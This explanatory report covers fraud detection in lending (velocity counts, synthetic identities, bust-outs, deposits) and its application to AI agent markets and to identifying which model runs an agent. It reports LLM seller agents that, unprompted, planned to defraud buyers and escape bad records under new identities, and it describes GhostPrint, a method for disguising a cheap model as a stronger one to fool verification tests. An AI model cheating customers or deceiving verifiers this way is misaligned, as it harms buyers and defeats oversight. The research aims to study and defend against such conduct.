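Kevari, which sells velocity data from thousands of financial institutions, illustrates its service with five requests made in the name of John Smith at five institutions in one week. The name alone proves little, because the United States has many John Smiths, but if all five requests also give the address 12 Elm Street, they almost certainly involve the same man or someone posing as him. Another warning sign Kevari lists is a name, Social Security number and address that keep reappearing with different phone numbers and email addresses. The lender detects this by counting how many different phone numbers appear with that combination.

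The number of possible counts grows quickly. Eight identity elements form 28 pairs, and counting each pair over eleven time windows gives 308 counts. *Application Fraud Detection*, a public programming project, built a few hundred variables from velocities and similar measures, then kept the 30 most useful.

Matching on larger combinations of identity elements produces fewer accidental matches, but a fraudster can avoid a match by changing one element. Phua and colleagues first linked applications only if at least three elements matched. This would miss a fraudster who repeated only one or two, so they also counted repeats of single elements.

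Even three matching details can have an innocent explanation. If John Smith and Joan Smith give the same address, phone number and date of birth, they may be one fraudster, twins, or one person who mistyped a letter. Phua and colleagues therefore gave less weight to the most common patterns of matching details, because they assumed that most of these came from families and housemates. Without this step, they had about 10 percent more false positives.

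### How well the counts work

Little evidence has been published, because much of the work on application fraud is proprietary. *System and method for identity-based fraud detection* (Shao, Hong and colleagues, 2010), an ID Analytics patent, explains why a match on one detail causes false alarms, but it gives no detection rates.

The clearest figures come from *Implications of Data Sources and Variables in Predicting Fraud at Application* (Wolcott, 2017), a study by the credit bureau Equifax of Canadian credit applications, mostly from late 2009. Wolcott compared fraud scores built with and without data on past applications, using the KS statistic, which is the largest gap at any cut-off between the percentage of frauds flagged and the percentage of other applications flagged. A score based only on the current application had a KS of 48.0. Adding data on past applications raised it to 59.5,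 and adding credit files as well raised it to 60.6.

Not all of that large improvement came from velocity, because the data on past applications also showed whether applicants had contradicted themselves or reused details from a known fraud. The data were also more useful against other kinds of manipulation than against synthetic identities. For synthetic identities, the general character of the credit file mattered more than recent activity, probably because, as Wolcott suggests, such files seldom show a burst of activity.

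With all the data combined, the worst-scoring 1 percent of applications included 34 percent of known frauds but only 24 percent of known synthetic identities. The worst 5 percent included half of the synthetic identities. A lender that reviewed the worst 1 percent would find roughly one known synthetic identity in every 400 applications.

Phua and colleagues reported their results as F-measures. An F-measure is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent and the share of frauds that the method flags. Their best method scored about 0.25, against roughly 0.03 to 0.08 for five standard machine-learning methods. At least one of its two shares was therefore about 25 percent or less, but they kept the separate figures confidential.

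They had also removed 90 percent of the applications not known to be fraudulent, so false alarms would be more common in real use. But many frauds in the data had no label, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct.

Phua and colleagues conclude that successful fraud appears as sudden spikes in repeated details, but their method of scoring spikes gives this only limited support. It divides the window into ten steps and weights the latest step at 20 percent and the average of the earlier nine at 80 percent. A detail that recurs at a constant rate therefore scores five times as high as one that reaches the same rate only in the latest step. The results are better evidence that repetition indicates fraud than that sudden spikes do.

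### What velocity catches and misses

Velocity checks are most useful against a fraudster who applies repeatedly until some lender approves. If Sam's creator tries eight lenders in a week, each lender sees one application, but a credit bureau or other shared service counts all eight. Socure found that about a quarter of fraud attempts on government agencies targeted more than one agency, so shared counts can help outside lending too.

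Counts are also available immediately. In Wolcott's data, investigators needed weeks to confirm half of the frauds and about six months to confirm 90 percent. A lender that waited for a phone number to appear on a list of known frauds could approve many more applications that used it in the meantime.

But Sam's later behaviour would not trigger the check, because once Sam has a card, the fraudster can make a few purchases a month and repay them, as an honest customer would. Velocity checks also miss elements that a fraudster uses only once. Counts of devices and internet addresses cover only online applications, and only about half of synthetic identities apply through digital channels, according to ID Analytics figures that the Federal Reserve cites.

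A fraudster who learns the threshold can stay just below it. Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing Playbooks* (2026) argues that fraudsters no longer have to guess how detection works, and it lists velocity among the common signals. Phua and colleagues tried to make guessing harder by having their program change its settings and the elements it counted. But they tested it on old applications, so the applicants could not react to the changes.

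### When honest activity is fast

Velocity checks work on people because an honest person has little reason to make ten credit applications in a day, and filling in ten forms is tedious. Neither is true of software. A velocity check on AI agents may have to tolerate a lot of honest bulk activity, as registrations in ERC-8004, the public registry for agents, show. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 of 17,182 registration transactions on Ethereum (2.6 percent) registered more than one agent, but these created 15,607 of the 32,343 agents (48.3 percent). The median batch had 10 agents and the largest had 182.

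A rule against bulk registration would therefore flag almost half of Ethereum's agents. Some owners may be spammers and others may be reserving identities for later, but the size of a batch does not show which.

It would also be easy to avoid. On the blockchain BSC, batches created only 22 agents, yet one unidentified account received 3,200 agents registered one at a time. Counting agents per account would flag this, but it would also flag Nookplot, the platform on Base that passed nearly all of its thousands of identities to other addresses.

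Some rules designed for people would fail in the opposite direction. When Phua and colleagues looked for spikes, they ignored any repeat within 60 minutes because it was probably a mistake by a customer or an employee. An agent could place a thousand orders in that hour, and their program would not count any of them as repeats.

The most suspicious count in the ERC-8004 data comes from one reviewer on Base, who rated the same agent 1,181 times. The study covers about 100 days on Base, so this reviewer averaged at least 12 ratings a day. That is slow for software, but most reviewers rated any one agent only a few times. No agent in the study had more than 1,552 ratings, so this reviewer wrote at least 76 percent of the agent's ratings, enough to control even their median.

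The reviewer may have been honest. A program that checked every hour whether the agent was online and posted the result would produce 1,181 ratings in about seven weeks. But whatever the motive, a buyer would be wrong to treat these ratings as 1,181 independent opinions, because they all come from one reviewer. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting how much each reviewer can contribute to a score.

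### Counts that keep their meaning

A count is useful if honest parties have a reason to keep it low and dishonest ones cannot easily spread their activity over more identities. Counts per agent identifier meet neither condition. An honest shopping service may use one identifier for thousands of orders, and a fraudster can easily create a new identifier for each order.

Suppose a shop sells coffee grinders at a discount and allows two per customer. A shopping service places 3,000 orders, one for each of its customers, while a reseller uses 300 agents to buy 300 grinders for itself. The shop would get these counts:

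| Orders counted per | Shopping service | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | 3,000, if all instances share one | 1 |
| Operator | 3,000 | 300 |
| Principal | 1 | 300 |
| Payment card | 1 | 300 with one card, 1 with 300 cards |

If the shop counted by agent identifier, it would block the shopping service and let the reseller through. Counting by operator would catch the reseller but still block the service. Only counting by principal gives the right answer in both cases, since the café owner wants one grinder however fast her agent works.

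The principal is hard to identify. The shopping service can name a customer for every order, but a dishonest service could invent the customers. Payment cards are a reasonable substitute because a bank has normally identified the holder. But some banks let a customer create many card numbers, and then the bank can count purchases per customer more reliably than the shop can.

Where no bank is involved, as with most ERC-8004 ratings, a registry can count reviewers per funding source. Relative velocity could help distinguish private funders from cryptocurrency exchanges, whose customers are mostly strangers to one another. An exchange that funds 1,000 new accounts every day has a relative velocity of about 1. A private account that funds 20 reviewers in one afternoon, and nobody else that month, has a relative velocity of 30. Relative velocity would not catch a fraudster who funded each reviewer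 directly from the exchange, because 20 more withdrawals would hardly change the exchange's rate.

Counts per counterparty measure how often the same two parties deal with each other. They would catch the reviewer with 1,181 ratings, and an honest customer would rarely have reason to rate one agent so often. But a fraudster can evade them by writing one rating from each of 1,181 accounts. The 80 accounts on Base that each gave the same score to ten agents would probably pass, since none of them needed to rate any agent twice. A registry would have to limit both the ratings per pair and the total influence of reviewers with a common funder. Xiong and colleagues propose a similar combination, with limits for each principal or group of linked accounts instead of each address.

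## Bust-outs: fraud after a period of good behaviour

A velocity check does not catch Sam, the invented copywriter, while the fraudster quietly uses Sam's card and repays on time. During this stage, known as cultivation, the lender raises Sam's credit limit because of the good repayment record, so it loses more in the eventual bust-out than it would have on a new customer.

An AI agent's operator can do the same by serving customers well for months and then keeping their money. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this attack on reputation systems "oscillation", since the attacker may do it repeatedly. It also describes a related attack, "whitewashing", in which the attacker drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one.

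### From $20,000 to $40,000

Cultivating a synthetic identity mostly takes time, and lenders' own systems can speed it up. The Federal Reserve notes that a synthetic identity with a high credit score may receive a pre-approved offer of another account through a bank's marketing campaign.

The fraudster can even take more than the credit limit, because a payment needs time to clear. The Federal Reserve gives this example:

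1. The fraudster spends all of a $20,000 credit line.
2. The fraudster pays off the balance with a bad cheque or from a fake bank account.
3. The lender posts the payment before it clears, so $20,000 is available again.
4. The fraudster spends that as well.
5. The payment bounces, and the fraudster disappears with $40,000 in cash or goods.

Some fraudsters also falsely claim identity theft, so that the bank reverses the charges and reopens the credit line.

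Few lenders can tell in advance which accounts will end this way. In 2019 the Federal Reserve cited a TransUnion finding that lenders had written off as bad debt less than 30 percent of the likely synthetic accounts in a typical portfolio. The Federal Reserve inferred that the rest were behaving normally for the time being.

That is probably true of many of them, but the figure doesn't show how many were going to bust out. Some may have belonged to real people whom TransUnion wrongly classed as synthetic. Others may have belonged to people who used a made-up identity to get credit but intended to repay. Either way, a lender that looked only at repayment would have seen nothing wrong with most of the accounts TransUnion suspected.

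### What it costs to lose a good record

A good record is a reason to trust someone with a sum of money only if they would lose more by ruining the record than they would gain by taking the money.

Suppose an agent earns its operator $100 a month, and the operator values each month's income at 98 percent of the month before. The agent's future income is worth 100 + 98 + 96.04 + ... = 100/(1 − 0.98) = $5,000 to the operator. Customers might take $5,000 as the most they can safely entrust to this agent.

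But the operator can cheat and start again under a new identity. If the new identity earns nothing for six months and the full $100 a month after that, cheating costs the operator only six months' income:

5,000 × (1 − 0.98⁶) ≈ $571

If the new identity needs sixty months to regain full income, the cost is much higher:

5,000 × (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) ≈ $3,512

A customer who pays $1,000 in advance is therefore fairly safe if trust takes sixty months to rebuild, but not if it takes six. In the six-month case, the operator can also cheat repeatedly. Taking $1,000 every six months is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.98⁶), or about $8,760, compared with $5,000 for staying honest.

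The fraudster behind Sam is harder to deter than this agent. An agent that sells a service makes money in every honest month, so it has an income to lose. The fraudster earns nothing by repaying Sam's credit card on time. Sam's record is valuable to the fraudster mainly because it will eventually let Sam borrow a larger sum, so even a long record gives the fraudster no reason to stay honest.

The calculation also assumes that the operator wants to stay in business. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than they did on average over their time as sellers. Some may have stopped caring about their customers because they were about to leave. But sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, so bad feedback may have driven others out.

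### The price honest newcomers pay

If customers distrust every new identity for a long time, cheats have more to lose, but honest newcomers suffer too. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much of this distrust is unavoidable.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see what an identity has done, but not who is behind it. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

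If nobody can change identity, the players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, which makes cooperation the best choice for everyone. But if new identities are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could all agree to stop cooperating after a single offence, but then one malicious player, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

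In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players cheat them some of the time. Newcomers accept this because they will be established players in the next round. A cheat who takes a new identity becomes a newcomer again and has to go through the same treatment.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, and let *q* be the probability that an established player cheats a newcomer. An established player who cheats another gains 1 extra point now. There is a 90 percent chance that the cheat is still playing in the next round, this time as a newcomer, which has two costs:

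- The cheat has a 90 percent chance of meeting an established player, who with probability *q* turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 1. This costs 2 × 0.9*q* = 1.8*q* points on average.
- The cheat can no longer collect dues from newcomers, which were worth 0.1*q* points on average.

Cheating therefore brings no net gain if 0.9 × 1.9*q* is at least 1, so *q* must be at least 0.58. At that level an honest newcomer expects to lose about 0.05 points in the first round, instead of gaining 1. Established players recover only half of what newcomers lose, so the market produces about 5 percent less than it would with full cooperation. In general, if a share *α* of the players leaves after each round, the loss is *α*/(2 − *α*), so the loss grows with turnover.

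They then prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour in this game does much better, as long as the market is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Free identities therefore create some distrust of newcomers, and just asking people to be more open-minded won't remove it. But the proof assumes that players don't know when they will leave, whereas a fraudster planning a bust-out does, so dues alone would not stop the fraud.

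In real markets, dues take milder forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and new sellers who had to accept lower prices. Limiting newcomers to small sums at first also deters cheats, but in the model it is less efficient than dues because the newcomer's loss benefits nobody.

A market could instead charge an entry fee for each identity. This is simple, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest poor people. Another option is a deposit that cheats forfeit. Honest newcomers would eventually get their money back, but someone with authority would have to decide who had cheated.

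### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents and adds that customers trust a reputable agent with more money. It describes a reputation by its level (how good the ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports them). An agent with perfect ratings from two customers has the same level as one with perfect ratings from 2,000, but much less maturity. Level and maturity together determine *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent.

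In each period the agent either works honestly or makes a "one-shot deviation", which is the model's version of a bust-out. An honest agent keeps a fee, a fraction *f* of the volume, and decides how much effort to put into its work. A cheat takes a larger fraction, *θ*, pays a reset cost to get back into business, and continues with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The agent compares these two totals:

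- **Honesty:** the fee, minus the cost of effort, plus the future value of its present reputation.
- **Cheating:** the money taken, minus the reset cost, plus the future value of the reputation it restarts with.

A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose by cheating, but also more money to take now. If the amount it can take grows faster than the income it would lose, the agents with the best reputations have the strongest incentive to cheat.

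The numbers in their simulations show how this can happen. The fee is 6 percent of the volume, a cheat can take 70 percent, and the reset cost is 0.05 on a scale where the largest possible volume is 1. Suppose income in the next period is worth 90 percent as much as income now, and that reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's volume stays the same. Its fees are then worth 0.06*v*/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6*v*. A cheat takes 0.7*v*, pays 0.05 and restarts with an identity worth only about 0.005. Cheating pays if

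0.7*v* − 0.05 + 0.005 > 0.6*v*

which is true if *v* is more than about 0.45. Agents with less business than that stay honest, and busier ones cheat. A customer who chose the busiest agent because it had the most to lose would be making a mistake. But if income in the next period is worth 95 percent as much as income now, the honest agent's fees are worth 1.2*v*, and no agent gains by cheating.

### What a deposit changes

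Gatta and colleagues then make the agent put down a deposit, proportional to its volume, that it loses if it cheats. If tying up the money costs the agent 3 percent of the deposit in each period, a deposit of about 8 percent of volume is enough to stop all cheating in the 90 percent example. On the same figures, an operator who is about to leave the market would have to deposit about 66 percent of volume, because it has no future fees to protect and no reset cost to pay.

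They also solved the full model, in which reputations do change, for a grid of 300 levels and 300 degrees of maturity. They found the following:

- Larger deposits generally reduced the share of reputations at which cheating paid, and so did giving more weight to future income.
- Cheating generally paid at fewer reputations if the cheat had to restart with a new identity than if it kept the old one with a worse rating. A cheat that keeps its identity also keeps the maturity of its record, which still attracts customers.
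- The simplified calculation was almost exact when the latest ratings made up 0.1 percent of an agent's reputation. It became less accurate as that share rose towards 20 percent, and temptation then no longer rose steadily with reputation.

Identities that are easy to obtain can still do harm, despite the finding about new identities. Forcing an agent to restart deters cheating because the agent loses its old record, but that record is worth little if the agent can replace it in six months.

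Deposits also affect honest agents. Tying up money makes each sale less profitable, so an agent has less reason to work for a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort of an agent that always stays honest and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the deposit would also help by reducing the cost of tying up the money.

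These results show what could happen, and their direction matters more than the exact percentages. Gatta and colleagues chose the parameters themselves and assume that a cheat always loses the deposit. They also leave out forged ratings, which would let a cheat rebuild a reputation faster.

### Deposits in a simulated market

There is some experimental evidence that deposits influence AI agents. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, set up a market in which copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, traded with one another. Only the seller knew a product's quality until the buyer had paid. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product, $1 by honestly selling a low-quality one, and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality.

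In one version of the market, sellers had only their ratings to lose. Lei and colleagues questioned the sellers before they acted. Nobody had told the sellers to cheat or change identities, but every seller showed an intention to cheat before leaving the market, and in 63 percent of cases they showed an intention to shed a bad record by returning under a new identity.

In the other version, a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, leaving the seller with a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of false claims, cheating earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. An honest sale of a high-quality product is more profitable if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

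With deposits, the average number of fraudulent sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13 percent of all sales to 3 percent. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled, partly because buyers bought more. The deposit was optional, which may explain why some fraud remained.

Deposits worked less well when messages told the sellers they were in a price war. Fraudulent sales then averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without. When the messages described higher platform fees or a debt crisis, deposits almost eliminated fraud. Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

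Deposits would also be harder to run in practice than in the experiment, where buyers always discovered the true quality and every justified challenge succeeded. A buyer can quickly tell that a coffee grinder doesn't work, but may need months to find out that an agent gave bad legal advice.

### Limiting what a cheat can take

Lenders rely more on limiting how much a borrower can take than on deposits. A new customer might get a $500 credit limit that rises slowly. The limit can make a bust-out unprofitable even though it doesn't change the fraudster's intentions. If the fraudster has to spend $800 on fees and labour before busting out with $500, creating Sam loses money.

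But a limit that rises from $500 to $20,000 after a few years of small purchases only makes the fraudster wait. Setting a separate limit for each identity also does little against someone with many identities. A fraudster with a hundred identities at $500 each can take $50,000, and software can build good records for a hundred agents with little more work than for one.

Delays also reduce losses. If the lender in the Federal Reserve's example had waited for the payment to clear before restoring the credit line, it would have lost $20,000 instead of $40,000. But honest customers would have to wait a few days to use their credit again. A lender could inconvenience fewer of them by waiting only when a payment is unusually large or comes from an unfamiliar bank account.

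For agents, escrow can provide the delay. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026 for escrow on a blockchain, in which an evaluator decides whether to release the customer's money to the agent or refund it. The agent then cannot simply take the money and disappear, but the customer has to trust the evaluator's judgement.

### One limit for all of a fraudster's identities

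*AgentValve* would limit the total that honest agents can lose to a fraudster, however many identities the fraudster has. Each link in its network has a capacity, which is the amount of money one agent is willing to risk on another. A payment can go ahead only if the links between the buyer and the seller have enough combined capacity to cover it.

Suppose the café owner's agent wants to pay $15 to a menu-design agent that it has never used. It trusts two other agents for $10 each, and each of those trusts the designer for $10. The payment can go ahead, with, for example, $10 of trust from one route and $5 from the other. The money goes straight to the designer, while the system reserves the trust along both routes so that no other payment can use it. The next step depends on the buyer's feedback:

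- **Positive:** the system releases the reserved trust and adds $15 of direct trust from the buyer to the designer.
- **Neutral, or no feedback before the deadline:** the system releases the reserved trust but adds none.
- **Negative:** the reserved trust disappears permanently.

Suppose the designer is a fraudster with thousands of other identities. Any route from an honest buyer to one of those identities must cross a link from an honest agent to the fraudster's group. If there are only two such links, worth $10 each, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any one time. Creating 10,000 more identities that trust one another for $1,000 each would not raise that limit.

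A new seller has no incoming trust, so it buys some from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system assumes is honest. The fee is non-refundable and equals the trust the seller receives. A fraudster who pays $20 to join and then steals $20 has gained nothing. Honest sellers must pay the fee too, which is also the drawback of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, but a seller with little money can start with a small amount of trust.

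A patient fraudster can still bust out. If a seller does $500 of good work, satisfied buyers add $500 of trust, and the seller can then steal about that much. But the victims' negative feedback would remove that trust, and regaining it would take new sales to honest buyers. The size of a bust-out therefore depends on how much honest business came before it. With a credit card, by contrast, a few years of small purchases may be enough to get a $20,000 limit.

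### How AgentValve performed

The researchers tested AgentValve on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions. Even when they added as many as 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk never exceeded the original limit. Two simpler rules, which set limits by the number of good ratings or the value of reported sales, allowed 10,000 times as much. Neither rule had any defence against fake identities, so the comparison was bound to favour AgentValve. A mathematical proof gives stronger support for the limit, and the tests mainly confirm that the software follows it.

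Malicious buyers can also attack the system by leaving false negative feedback that destroys trust between honest agents. They first have to pay honest sellers to gain any trust. If a route can have at most *H* links, each dollar they pay can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of trust. With *H* = 16, an attack on an artificial network reached the limit of 15 dollars of trust per dollar paid, while attacks on the Ethereum network destroyed about 3 dollars on average.

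Shorter routes would reduce this damage but block more honest payments. On the Ethereum network, AgentValve approved 13 percent of test payments when it allowed a single route of at most two links, and 50 percent when it allowed up to eight routes of ten links each. Most of the remaining payments were impossible at any setting because the network had too little trust to support them. On a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, the eight-route setting approved every payment. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market, but at present it would refuse about half of honest buyers' payments.

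It costs between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve a payment to a seller the buyer already trusts directly, and more when the trust runs through intermediaries. That is negligible for a $200 coffee grinder but too much for an agent that buys data for a few cents at a time.

The proof assumes that the TrustRoots and the blockchain are reliable and that honest buyers report problems before the deadline. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If the café owner notices only after the deadline that the designer copied someone else's menu, the system has already released the trust, and the designer can use it to cheat another customer. The $20 limit applies at any one moment, so the total loss over a year could be much larger.

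A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice problems but keep trust locked for longer. Malicious buyers could then block the routes that honest buyers need by making payments and never leaving feedback. The researchers suggest different deadlines for different services but have not worked out how to set them.

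## Provenance: which model and configuration is behind an agent

Deposits and limits reduce what a dishonest operator can take, but they would not have helped the wholesaler whose customer promised a well-tested model and quietly installed another. The wholesaler's risk was a leaked price list, not an unpaid bill. Before relying on such a promise, it needs to know whether four separate claims are true:

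- **Release:** a particular developer released this model.
- **Model:** the agent is running that model.
- **Configuration:** the model has the stated instructions, tools and permissions.
- **No change:** nothing has changed since someone last checked.

A bank that inspects a driving licence wants to know whether the state issued it and whether it belongs to the person at the counter. A stolen licence is genuine but belongs to someone else. Similarly, a developer can sign a model file, and anyone can check the signature, but a genuine file on the customer's server does not prove that this model answers the wholesaler's messages. The bank can compare the licence's photograph with the person, but the wholesaler has no equivalent for an agent, so it has to infer the model from the agent's behaviour or get evidence from the machine that runs it. It also has to keep checking, in case the model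 changes.

### Asking the agent

Asking an agent which model it runs is nearly useless. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 8 percent of the answers were right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" every time.

Indirect questions work much better. When Yan and colleagues told models to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. Inferring an agent's model or configuration from its behaviour in this way is called fingerprinting. CAPTA uses multiple-choice questions of this kind, which a website can present in place of the puzzles that tell people from bots. The researchers put each question to each model about 50 times and recorded how often it chose each option. To identify an agent, they look up how likely each model was to give each of the agent's answers, multiply each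 model's probabilities together, and pick the model with the highest product.

Asking ten questions identified the right model 99.0 percent of the time. In four real agent products, accuracy was 94.1 percent after one round of ten questions and 99.7 percent after three. The lowest accuracy after one round was 67 percent, for Claude Sonnet 5 in a product called OpenClaw, which warns its model not to trust outside content. That warning may have changed the answers.

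The questions cost the agent's operator less than five cents per round, but a dishonest operator could forward them to the model it claims to use. Honest operators also have a reason to refuse to answer, because a website that recognises a model can choose the manipulation most likely to work on it. Yan and colleagues present CAPTA as a security risk for this reason.

### Clicks and pauses

A website can also identify a model from its behavior on the page, without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models carry out 1,050 tasks each on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. They trained a classifier on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

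The easiest model to identify had an F1 score of 96 percent on one of the Wikipedia tasks, the highest for any model. The average F1 score over all models and tasks, called macro F1, was 75 percent. That is far better than guessing, which would be right about 7 percent of the time.

The classifier also needs a long visit to score well. Its average score was 27 percent after ten recorded events, 56 percent after 50 and 72 percent after 100. An agent that goes straight to a coffee grinder and buys it may leave before the shop has recorded enough events to identify the agent's model.

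The classifier's most useful clues were about timing, such as how long an agent waited before it first acted. Random delays of a few seconds therefore made the classifier much worse. It largely recovered after retraining on delayed sessions, when it relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked.

A bigger problem for a shop is the harness, the software that passes web pages to the model and carries out its instructions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it performed close to chance. Training it on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74 and 81 percent. The classifier had learned to recognise a model in a particular harness, so an operator that changed only the harness could appear to have changed the model.

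### Conversations and hidden instructions

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a way to identify models from ordinary conversation. A "detective" program chatted with agents about topics such as customer support and negotiation. A classifier then used word choice, punctuation and reply length to pick the right model from six candidates 98 percent of the time. It could even distinguish two sizes of the same model with 95 percent accuracy.

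White and colleagues also tried to recognise an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions in its configuration. Operators can write any number of these, so nobody can collect examples of them all. The researchers instead trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from agents with the same model and system prompt. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. In the main test, both agents in each pair used the same model, so only the prompt could differ.

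The program's AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with 50. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so random guessing gives 0.5. With 50 conversations per agent and one possible threshold, the program detected 76 percent of matching pairs and wrongly matched 7.3 percent of non-matching pairs.

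The program also worked fairly well outside the laboratory. Its AUC for recognising five airlines' chatbots, after the researchers had removed the airlines' names and disguised the flight details, was 0.87, rising to 0.93 with more text. For suspected scammers on social media and WhatsApp, it was 0.81. When another model reworded every reply, the AUC fell by about 0.10, but combining ten pairs of conversations raised it to 0.94.

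This test is useful for checking the claim that nothing has changed, because the wholesaler can compare this month's conversations with last month's without knowing the instructions. At the threshold above, the test would detect about 93 percent of changes to the system prompt, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 24 percent of cases where nothing had changed.

### Coding agents

A company that rents a model for its coding agent can run more demanding tests, because it controls the harness and the files. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models three small programming jobs, each in two versions. In one version of the second job, the first test run failed with a temporary error, and the researchers recorded whether the agent tried again or looked for the cause. In one version of the third, an outdated test contradicted the instructions, and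 the agent had to decide which to follow.

The six runs produced 272 measurements, which the researchers compared with earlier runs of each model. They identified the right model 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which of three harnesses they used. Three methods designed for ordinary text did worse, and the best of them in each harness was about 20 percentage points behind on average.

*AgentProv* (2026) tests a similar rented service by checking which tools the model chooses. The test requires a trusted copy of the claimed model for comparison, and the paper describes the result as strong evidence but "not a complete identity certificate".

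### Models the tester has never seen

Most of these figures come from closed tests, in which the right answer is always on the list. But an agent may run a model that the tester has never examined. A good method should then return "unknown", which is harder than choosing from a list.

Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and checked whether the classifier could recognize the omitted model's sessions as unfamiliar. Most AUCs were above 0.60, only a little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. The AUC was as low as 0.38 for Seed-2.0-Lite, even though it was the easiest model to identify when included.

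Wang and colleagues kept 16 models on their list and also tested the method on four unlisted models. On one harness, it correctly identified 76 percent of runs by listed models and misidentified 15 percent of runs by unlisted models as listed ones. If a marketplace had 1,000 agents and ten secretly ran unlisted models, the method would catch eight or nine of the ten at these rates, but it would also reject or misidentify about 240 honest agents.

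CAPTA did better in a test with 20 known models, five unknown ones and 30 questions, rejecting 90 percent of the unknown models and correctly identifying 95 percent of the known ones. At that rate, the marketplace would wrongly question about 50 honest agents. But the test put the questions directly to the models, without the harnesses and instructions that can change an agent's answers.

New versions of known models cause the same difficulty, since a legitimate update may look like a secret replacement. Adding a version to CAPTA costs only about $5 to $17, but someone has to learn of every release and add it.

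Open-weight models are harder to keep up with because anyone can train them further and publish the result, but it may still be possible to identify the original developer. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested specially constructed prompts on modified versions of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts identified 94 and 88 percent of the further-trained versions, with almost no false matches. This supports the claim about release, but descent from a safe model is weak evidence that an agent is safe, because someone may have altered the model, as the wholesaler's customer did after downloading one.

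### Imitating another model

A dishonest operator can also train a cheap model to pass as an expensive one. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) present GhostPrint, a method that trains the weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to the kinds of question a tester would ask. They also build a copy of the test and give extra weight to the answers that pass it. They assume the operator knows how the test works but not exactly which questions will come up.

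They tried this with small models from three families against three tests. LLMmap asks questions designed to reveal a model's identity, LLM-idio looks for a characteristic style in ordinary answers, and MET compares the statistical distribution of answers. The table gives the range across the three families:

| Test | Weak model accepted before training | Weak model accepted after training | Real strong model accepted |
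|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| LLM-idio | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| MET | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

Imitating a model from a different family was harder on two of the tests. LLMmap accepted these imitations at most 6 percent of the time and MET at most 33 percent, but LLM-idio accepted at least 95 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also explain mathematically why a simple test is easy to fool. They consider a single layer of each model. Let *R* be the difference between the strong and weak models' weight matrices, and let *C* be a matrix that represents what the test can detect. Cheap training methods can add only a correction of limited rank, *r*, which roughly means that they can adjust the model in *r* independent directions. After the best possible correction, the largest difference the test can still detect is

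σ*ᵣ*₊₁(*C*ᵀ*R*)

which is the (*r* + 1)th largest singular value of the matrix *C*ᵀ*R*. If the test is sensitive to no more than *r* directions, this value is zero and the imitation is perfect as far as the test can tell. It is still imperfect elsewhere, so a tester benefits from asking many different kinds of question.

Imitation also did not make the weak models more capable. The Gemma model that passed LLMmap 95 percent of the time solved 9 percent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 50 percent for the model it imitated. A wholesaler could therefore include difficult tasks in its test. Such tasks would work less well for the Phi-3 models, because the imitator solved 78 percent and the real model 86 percent, but a customer would also lose less from that substitution.

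Zhang and colleagues did not test large current models, and nobody has tried the attack on the coding-agent method. Wang and colleagues tested only simpler tricks, such as telling a model to hide its name. Until someone tries the attack on that method, the high accuracy figures apply mainly to operators who are not trying to deceive the tester.

### Why the same model doesn't mean the same operator

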